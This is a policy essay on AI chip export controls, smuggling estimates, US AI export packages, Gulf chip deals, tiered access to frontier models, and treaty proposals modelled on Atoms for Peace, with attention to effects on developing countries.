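On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, described the outcome as licensing in practice, even though an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

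The episode is hard to reconcile with how BIS had long read its own rules. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau had generally held that letting foreigners use software on an American server wasn't an export, provided they couldn't download it. Five months after the withdrawal, BIS deleted the one written control on model weights. The episode showed what can happen without published law, and foreign customers now have less of it to consult.

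To supporters of restrictions, the events of June showed that controlled access works as promised, because the government could stop the use of a model it was worried about. But nineteen days without access is long enough to break a foreign customer's service if it has no fallback. These customers would be sensible to keep an open-weight model in reserve, and the best open-weight models are Chinese.

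### How many chips get through

Estimates of chip smuggling differ widely, partly because they count different things. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, worked from incomplete evidence such as press reports and estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, apparently a running total, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary. That is 750,000 to a million chips if each needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling.

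C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found at least 56 restricted chips in the purchasing records of Chinese universities and research institutes from July 2025 to January 2026. This count is a minimum because the biggest buyers of smuggled chips don't publish their purchasing records. The chips cost $1.7 million in total, or about $30,000 each, close to what a legal buyer elsewhere might pay. If that price is typical, the controls weren't making chips much more expensive for those who could get them.

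In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced a guilty plea in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. In March 2026, it charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, over an alleged scheme to send servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors put that company's purchases at about $2.5 billion. These cases show that large-scale diversion happens and make BIS's interest in Southeast Asia reasonable, but they don't show what share of diversion the authorities catch.

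Chinese companies often didn't need to smuggle chips. BIS had advised in 2009 that renting out computing power wasn't an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. So a Chinese company that couldn't lawfully import a chip could rent one in Malaysia. SemiAnalysis said ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had unfettered access to chips abroad through cloud companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called remote access "a path of least resistance" for restricted buyers.

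The November rule closes much of that path, at least on paper. Data centres already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop serving them. By early December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled, which suggests that they are taking the rule seriously. SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese developers may move training home and use foreign data centres to run finished models.

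Washington has meanwhile been loosening its own controls on chip sales to China. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing licence applications for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The Institute for Progress (2026), another think tank, estimated that this could allow sales of up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could make itself that year. It is hard to justify requiring licences for Indonesia to prevent chips from reaching China while Washington considers allowing direct sales there.

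### Nvidia's case against controls

Nvidia has fought these rules for years. It called the Diffusion Rule misguided, and Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said in May 2025 that export controls had failed. He said they had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95% to 50% and given Chinese competitors a reason to improve. That November, the company told Reuters that it had "zero share" of China's AI data-centre market, according to allenarch.dev (2025). If Chinese companies and their customers abroad build on Huawei chips, the United States loses the sales and any influence that goes with them. Nvidia could lose customers such as Brazil and Indonesia, which have both joined WAICO.

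In 2025 Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and among live lobsters, which Nvidia dismissed as "tall tales". Nvidia's own sales later came under scrutiny. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026) reported that Huang resigned on 12 November 2026. He had admitted an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia has since set up a board committee on export controls.

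The best evidence that Huang was right about the market is that Chinese chipmaking has grown quickly under the controls. *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that American policy backfired, and cites a Chinese order that new state-funded data centres use domestic chips. But the article also reports that the order emerged shortly after Washington reversed its ban on selling advanced chips. If Beijing shuts out American chips even when they are on offer, it wants its own industry with or without the controls. The Institute for Security and Technology likewise sees no sign that the new sales policy has slowed China's push for self-sufficiency.

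Researchers who study the control of computing power, such as Lennart Heim, formerly of the RAND Corporation, add that the number of chips matters as well as their quality. A country with few chips might train one excellent model and then struggle to run it for millions of users or to test many new ideas. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in late 2025 that Huawei would produce only about 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese factories could make several million dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of Huawei's AI chips, if they prioritized those chips. Both estimates could be right, because Nvidia makes enormous numbers of much faster chips.

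The controls have probably reduced China's computing power and Nvidia's revenue substantially without keeping Chinese developers far from the frontier. Both sides usually overlook the effect on developing countries, which rely on free models that come mostly from Chinese companies short of chips. Rules that slow those companies will also slow the supply of free models to countries such as Ghana.

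### What a delay is worth

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using a combined index of many tests, it put the average lag at three months. Kimi K3's third place in one ranking in July 2026 suggests that the gap remains short. However, these comparisons measure the lag from a closed model's release, and leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released. Open models can also do better on popular tests than in practical use. For safety, the relevant lag is the time between a dangerous capability first appearing in any model and anyone being able to download a model that has it. That lag could be considerably longer, and nobody has measured it well.

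Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks that trying to stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading at all is a mistake. In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*, she writes that the first system with a new capability is expensive, so only a few companies have it, but the cost then drops until small groups can build or run an equivalent. To prevent that indefinitely, governments would have to monitor more and more ordinary computers. She would use the time before a capability spreads, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to patch software, screen orders for synthetic DNA and prepare for outbreaks.

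Hendrycks and colleagues mostly agree with her about what the time is for. They write that nonproliferation is no permanent solution but "gives time for policymakers to increase societal resilience". They differ over how hard to work at lengthening the delay, which depends on the danger. Three months might be enough for a well-run bank to fix its software, but it is too short to build a vaccine factory. If Barnett and Scher are right that defence against engineered diseases will stay far behind, even several years might not be enough, and the case for never publishing a model that could help create such diseases becomes very strong.

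The argument from delay supports holding back a few dangerous models much more strongly than it supports requiring licenses to export chips to Thailand. It also depends on defenders being able to use the time. Banks in New York may have spent months using a powerful hacking model to find their own weaknesses before its general release, while a bank in Dhaka that gets the model on release day has had no time to prepare. Unless some defenders in poorer countries get early access, restriction will mainly give time to the countries that already have the models.

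## Proposals to share on conditions

Some people want to supply AI to most countries while keeping some control over the chips, the models or who uses them. A supplier might insist on knowing where its chips are, limit its most dangerous model to vetted users, or ask a government to accept inspections in exchange for access. The United States already attaches conditions to chip exports on a large scale. It does so mainly to sell American technology and keep it from China, and any help to poorer countries is incidental.

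### A menu of American packages

President Trump ordered the Commerce Department in July 2025 to promote exports of complete American AI systems. The department's International Trade Administration published the rules in *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). Companies apply as a group, and each group must offer hardware, data pipelines, models, cybersecurity and applications for fields such as health or farming. They don't need a buyer when they apply. If Commerce approves a package, American officials present it to foreign governments. The companies may also get referrals for federal finance and faster review of their export licences, but approval doesn't guarantee a licence, a loan or a customer.

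Most of the conditions apply to the sellers. American content should normally make up at least 51% of the hardware's value. Chinese companies can't join a group, and a package can't include a Chinese model, even an open-weight one. In exceptional cases a foreign company may provide the models or most of the hardware, but only for its home country. An Indian developer could therefore supply the model in a package for India but not in one for Kenya. This is a small concession to governments that want sovereign AI, meaning infrastructure and models that their country owns or controls.

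Commerce had received 78 applications by the time they closed at the end of June 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November it chose 33 groups. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, after "Super Intelligence", the administration's new term for AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that from 30 November companies could also seek support for a single deal without offering every layer.

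The poorest countries may receive little of this. A Commerce official told Congress that the service promoting the packages abroad has about 200 staff and offices covering about 95% of world GDP, according to IANS' *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Low-income countries together produce less than 1% of world GDP, so the service could reach that coverage without an office in any of them.

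It is also unclear how many extra sales the programme will produce. In June, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that it could become a way of approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. Salesforce, which leads one of the chosen groups, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so it had little need for the programme to introduce it to foreign governments. But the warning came five months before Commerce chose any groups, and the November announcement named the groups without listing any sales. A federal loan that made a hospital system affordable in Zambia would be good evidence against the warning.

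### The Gulf deals

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are rich, so their chip deals are weak evidence of what poor countries need. But the deals are the most developed test of selling chips with conditions attached, and supporters want to copy them elsewhere. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the approvals as a "plug-and-play" framework that could extend to East Africa and South Asia.

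The Biden administration let Microsoft supply advanced AI technology to the Emirates in 2024 on condition that G42, an AI company backed by Abu Dhabi, cut its ties with Chinese technology firms. The deals grew much larger under Trump. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* cites reports that chips would be capped at 500,000 a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the Emirates. Saudi Arabia initially ordered 18,000 chips.

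That November, Commerce authorised exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to G42 and to Humain, its Saudi counterpart (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*). By the measure American export rules use, 35,000 GB300s have at least the processing power of 80,000 H100s, which exceeds the cap of about 50,000 H100s that the abandoned Diffusion Rule set for the whole country.

In July 2026 BIS replaced many of the individual licences for the Emirates with a list of approved recipients. The Emirati government, G42 and the local operations of companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI can now receive AI chips without a licence. Every end user must also be on the list, and the usual bans on certain uses and customers still apply. The law firm Morgan Lewis' guide *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) adds that approval for two Emirati AI companies lapses on 6 April 2027 unless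 they "become US companies" or BIS decides otherwise. The rule doesn't define what becoming a US company would involve.

Critics doubt that these terms are strict enough. Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that G42's earlier licences caused arguments inside the US government, partly because G42 might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce official told her that the new rule leaves no room for that debate. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the Emirati royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, found it unclear what the United States got in return for relaxing the controls.

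The administration responds that it got a military partner's help against Iran and a commitment to prevent diversion. The Emirates also reaffirmed a promise to match their AI building at home with investment in American data centres, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). Another defence is practical: inspectors can monitor a few enormous sites, many of them run by American companies, more easily than hundreds of small ones. But CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls* describes the American agency responsible for that monitoring as understaffed and underfunded.

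The larger problem with using these deals as a template is that Kenya can't offer matching investments in Virginia or much help in a war with Iran. A published security standard, with chips available to any country that met it, would be more useful to Kenya than a chance to negotiate. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, also calls for replacing one-off deals with a principled framework.

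### Democratic AI or market share

The companies that sell under these arrangements justify them differently. OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025, offering governments help with data centres, local versions of ChatGPT and funds for start-ups. It said this would spread "democratic AI", which included stopping governments from using AI to amass control. The scheme's first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies that bans political parties. That choice makes it hard to believe that democracy was a condition of the sale, though American suppliers might restrain the Emirati government more than Chinese ones would.

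Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a Senate committee that same month that the race with China would depend mainly on whose technology the rest of the world adopted. He cited Huawei's success in selling 5G networks as a warning that the first supplier is hard to replace. His argument applies equally to democracies and monarchies. It also serves the commercial interests of Microsoft, which planned to spend $15.2 billion in the Emirates between 2023 and 2029.

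Smith's argument is the more honest account of what American policy does. Omaar (2025), in *Comments to ITA on the AI Exports Program*, also advised Commerce to promote the programme on its economic and security benefits, not on values. Smith presents the difficulty of replacing a supplier as an advantage for Washington, but buyers might notice that this is the dependence many of them are trying to avoid.

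Winning the hardware market may not bring the influence he expects. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick, 2026) found at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, offering DeepSeek's latest model. Some of the money also goes back to China. Moonshot requires any company that serves its Kimi K3 model and has annual sales above $20 million to negotiate terms with it.

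Feldgoise and colleagues see this as a paradox in American strategy, but it benefits a start-up in Accra, which can rent a cheap Chinese model on good American chips from a company that neither government's propaganda office controls. The export programme's ban on Chinese models doesn't change much, since a customer who controls the servers can usually install another model later. Washington can use its control over chips to limit who runs very large systems, but it has little influence over which model people choose.

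### One model, two sets of safeguards

A supplier can also keep control of the model itself. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which use the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic controls access to both.

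Deciding access user by user is a better way to deal with dangerous knowledge than banning exports to whole countries. A virologist in Dakar could in principle get Mythos while a fraudster in Boston gets Fable. But this approach depends on vetting, which is easiest for organisations the supplier already knows. When Anthropic first gave outsiders access to a Mythos model in April 2026, its launch partners included Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase, and about 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. This made sense if the aim was to repair the most widely used code quickly, but Bangladesh's banks did not get a similar head start.

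Those banks do get some indirect protection. If Microsoft uses Mythos to find and repair a hole in Windows, every bank that installs the update is safer. But attackers can also learn from the update where the hole was, so a bank that installs it six months late may be worse off than before. Microsoft also won't find the holes in a payment system that a contractor in Dhaka wrote in 2009. A defender searching that code makes much the same requests of the model as an attacker would, and Fable's safeguards may block both.

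Bulelani Jili, who studies digital technology and politics in Africa, doubts that access alone would solve such problems. In *The Mythos of Digital Sovereignty* (2026), he says models like Claude Mythos raise questions about institutional capacity as well as access. He wrote in African Business' *Building AI on African terms* (2026) that data centres on African soil may "reproduce dependency" if outside firms finance, own and run them. He believes sovereignty requires African institutions to shape the supply chain, including how companies collect and govern data. *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty* (Jili, 2026), based on research in Kenya, argues that projects in the name of digital sovereignty can increase dependence.

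The 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank supports his emphasis on capacity. Hackers got into the bank's systems and sent false payment orders that took $81 million from its account in New York. Investigators said the bank had no firewall and used second-hand network switches that cost $10 each. A frontier model could have pointed out the missing firewall, but so could any competent engineer, and the bank would still have needed someone to buy and install one.

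Limited capacity is a poor reason to delay access, though, because people learn to use such tools by using them. Anthropic could give Mythos to national or regional cybersecurity teams, which would test systems for many banks and hospitals. It would then need to vet a few dozen teams instead of thousands of institutions. The teams would need money for staff and a guarantee that they wouldn't suddenly lose access, since the American government's order of June 2026 cut off vetted users along with everyone else.

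### Paying for skills

Donors can build some of that capacity with hardly any risk of proliferation. Britain, Canada, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced an £80 million AI for Development programme for Africa in November 2023. Its aims included at least eight AI research laboratories at African universities and work on tools for 46 African languages. Recordings of Hausa speech won't help anyone make a pathogen, and trained engineers keep their skills even if a supplier cuts off access to its AI.

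The obvious weakness is the small budget. It was worth about $100 million at the time, not much more than the estimated cost of the compute for training GPT-4, and is far too little to buy large amounts of computing power. It comes to about £1.5 million for each of Africa's 54 countries. Graduates may also emigrate, as many Indian researchers have. *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa's AI Future* (Okolo, 2026) describes development agencies as investing heavily in African AI research while China and the United States compete for influence, so other funding is available. The program is still valuable because any other kind of sharing will work better in a country with more people who understand the technology.

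### Atoms for Peace

The most ambitious proposals would replace company policies and one-off deals with a treaty. Their model is Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower announced at the United Nations in December 1953. The United States would help other countries use nuclear technology for electricity, medicine and research, and they would promise not to use that help for weapons. It supplied dozens of countries with research reactors, fuel and training. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957, and its inspectors came to verify such promises by counting nuclear material and checking what happened to it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 extended the exchange to all the states that joined. Those without nuclear weapons agreed to forgo them and accept inspections of all their nuclear material, and in return the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear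 technology.

Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI adapted the idea in a 2024 essay, *Chips for Peace*. He proposed that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe systems with countries that refrain from building dangerous ones, and use their control of the chip supply to stop outsiders from undercutting the arrangement.

Haydn Belfield, an AI governance researcher, proposed a more detailed version in 2025. An International AI Agency would check whether each country's regulation of frontier AI met a common standard. Under a treaty he calls the Secure Chips Agreement, only countries with certified regulation could import advanced chips, giving countries a reason to join. This would give Brazil, for example, more assurance than it gets from BIS, because it would know in advance what it had to do and an international agency would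 judge whether it had done it.

The nuclear record includes serious failures. Canada gave India a research reactor under a 1956 agreement that limited it to peaceful use, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it. The agreement predated the IAEA and did not provide for effective inspections. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974, which it called a peaceful explosion. Pakistan also received an American research reactor and training for its scientists, but its bomb owed more to enrichment designs that A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands.

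Scholars disagree about whether civilian nuclear assistance spreads weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist, found in 2009 that countries receiving peaceful nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in getting weapons. Nicholas Miller argued in 2017 that countries with nuclear power programmes hadn't been significantly more likely to get the bomb, partly because such programmes attract scrutiny and expose a country to sanctions. The two measured different things, since Fuhrmann's peaceful assistance included research reactors and visiting scholarships, while Miller studied power programmes. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and nine have them today. Inspections, American alliances and the cost of building a bomb probably all helped keep the number down.

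India's case is the most useful warning for AI because the supplier handed over equipment relying on a promise that no one could yet verify.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The biggest difference between nuclear material and AI models is that model weights can be copied perfectly. A country that gives away a kilogram of plutonium has one kilogram less, and the recipient can't duplicate it. Once weights have been shared, countries can't use a treaty to get them back or count the copies. Belfield avoids much of this problem by controlling chips, which are physical and difficult to make, but his treaty would do little about a dangerous model that already runs on a few chips.

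Checking how AI is used is also harder than checking how nuclear fuel is used. The isotope that sustains a chain reaction typically makes up about 3 to 5% of the uranium in reactor fuel, while weapons usually need about 90%, and an inspector can measure the difference. The same AI chips can forecast floods or search for security flaws in software, and they look the same doing either. Fable is the closest thing AI has to low-enriched fuel because it is a powerful system with safeguards against its most dangerous uses, but a clever user may get around them.

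When Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace in 1953, the American government owned the nuclear material it was offering, and American law didn't allow private ownership of that material until 1964. A president who proposed Chips for Peace today would be offering the products of Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI, whose shareholders might expect payment. The president could still use export licences to decide who was allowed to buy them. Those licences give Washington much of the control that ownership gave Eisenhower, but they don't make the chips any cheaper for countries such as Malawi.

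The nuclear comparison works better for large data centres. Advanced chips come from a handful of factories, and a site holding 100,000 of them is hard to hide because it uses as much electricity as a city. Chips also fall behind newer ones within a few years, so a country that breaks its promises risks losing access to new chips, much as a reactor operator risks losing its fuel supply. Suppliers will have less leverage if China can supply good chips in large numbers. The Soviet Union also had to choose whether to cooperate on nuclear controls, and it eventually worked with Washington on inspections. If China stayed out of a chip treaty, a country that disliked the terms could buy from China instead, and China already courts such countries through WAICO.

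### Whether the conditions would hold

Conditions can fail because the recipient cheats. A bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised places, according to WiredGov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). That would help with smuggling, but it wouldn't reveal whether an unauthorised customer was using a chip in an authorised place.

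They can also fail because the supplier abuses them, turning benefit sharing into the coercion that Dennis and colleagues warned about. In July 2025, Microsoft abruptly suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. The sanctions had a recognisable purpose, but India hadn't agreed to them.

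A summary in Just Security's *Export Controls* describes India as now hedging against heavy reliance on American technology because Washington has moved away from a rules-based export system. Companies can offer some reassurance, as Microsoft did in 2025 when it promised European customers that it would fight in court any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. Customers in developing countries, such as a bank in Nairobi, would presumably value the same promise.

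Conditions are much less open to abuse when they address a real risk and the recipient can read them before signing. A rule that Kenya's chips must stay in Kenya meets both tests, while a demand two years later that Kenya change its vote at the United Nations meets neither. Contracts could limit cut-offs to listed breaches, require notice except in an emergency, and let someone other than the supplier decide disputes. Belfield's agency could decide them, at least for chips. The UAE arrangement has no such independent party, because BIS wrote the list of approved companies and can change it.

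A recipient that keeps an open-weight model in reserve is protected if the supplier cuts off access, but it also has less reason to obey the supplier's legitimate conditions. This hardly matters for clinics and schools, because the supplier has little to fear from their use of AI, but it matters a great deal for a model that could help design a pathogen. Conditions on such a model will work only as long as nobody publishes the weights of an equally capable one.
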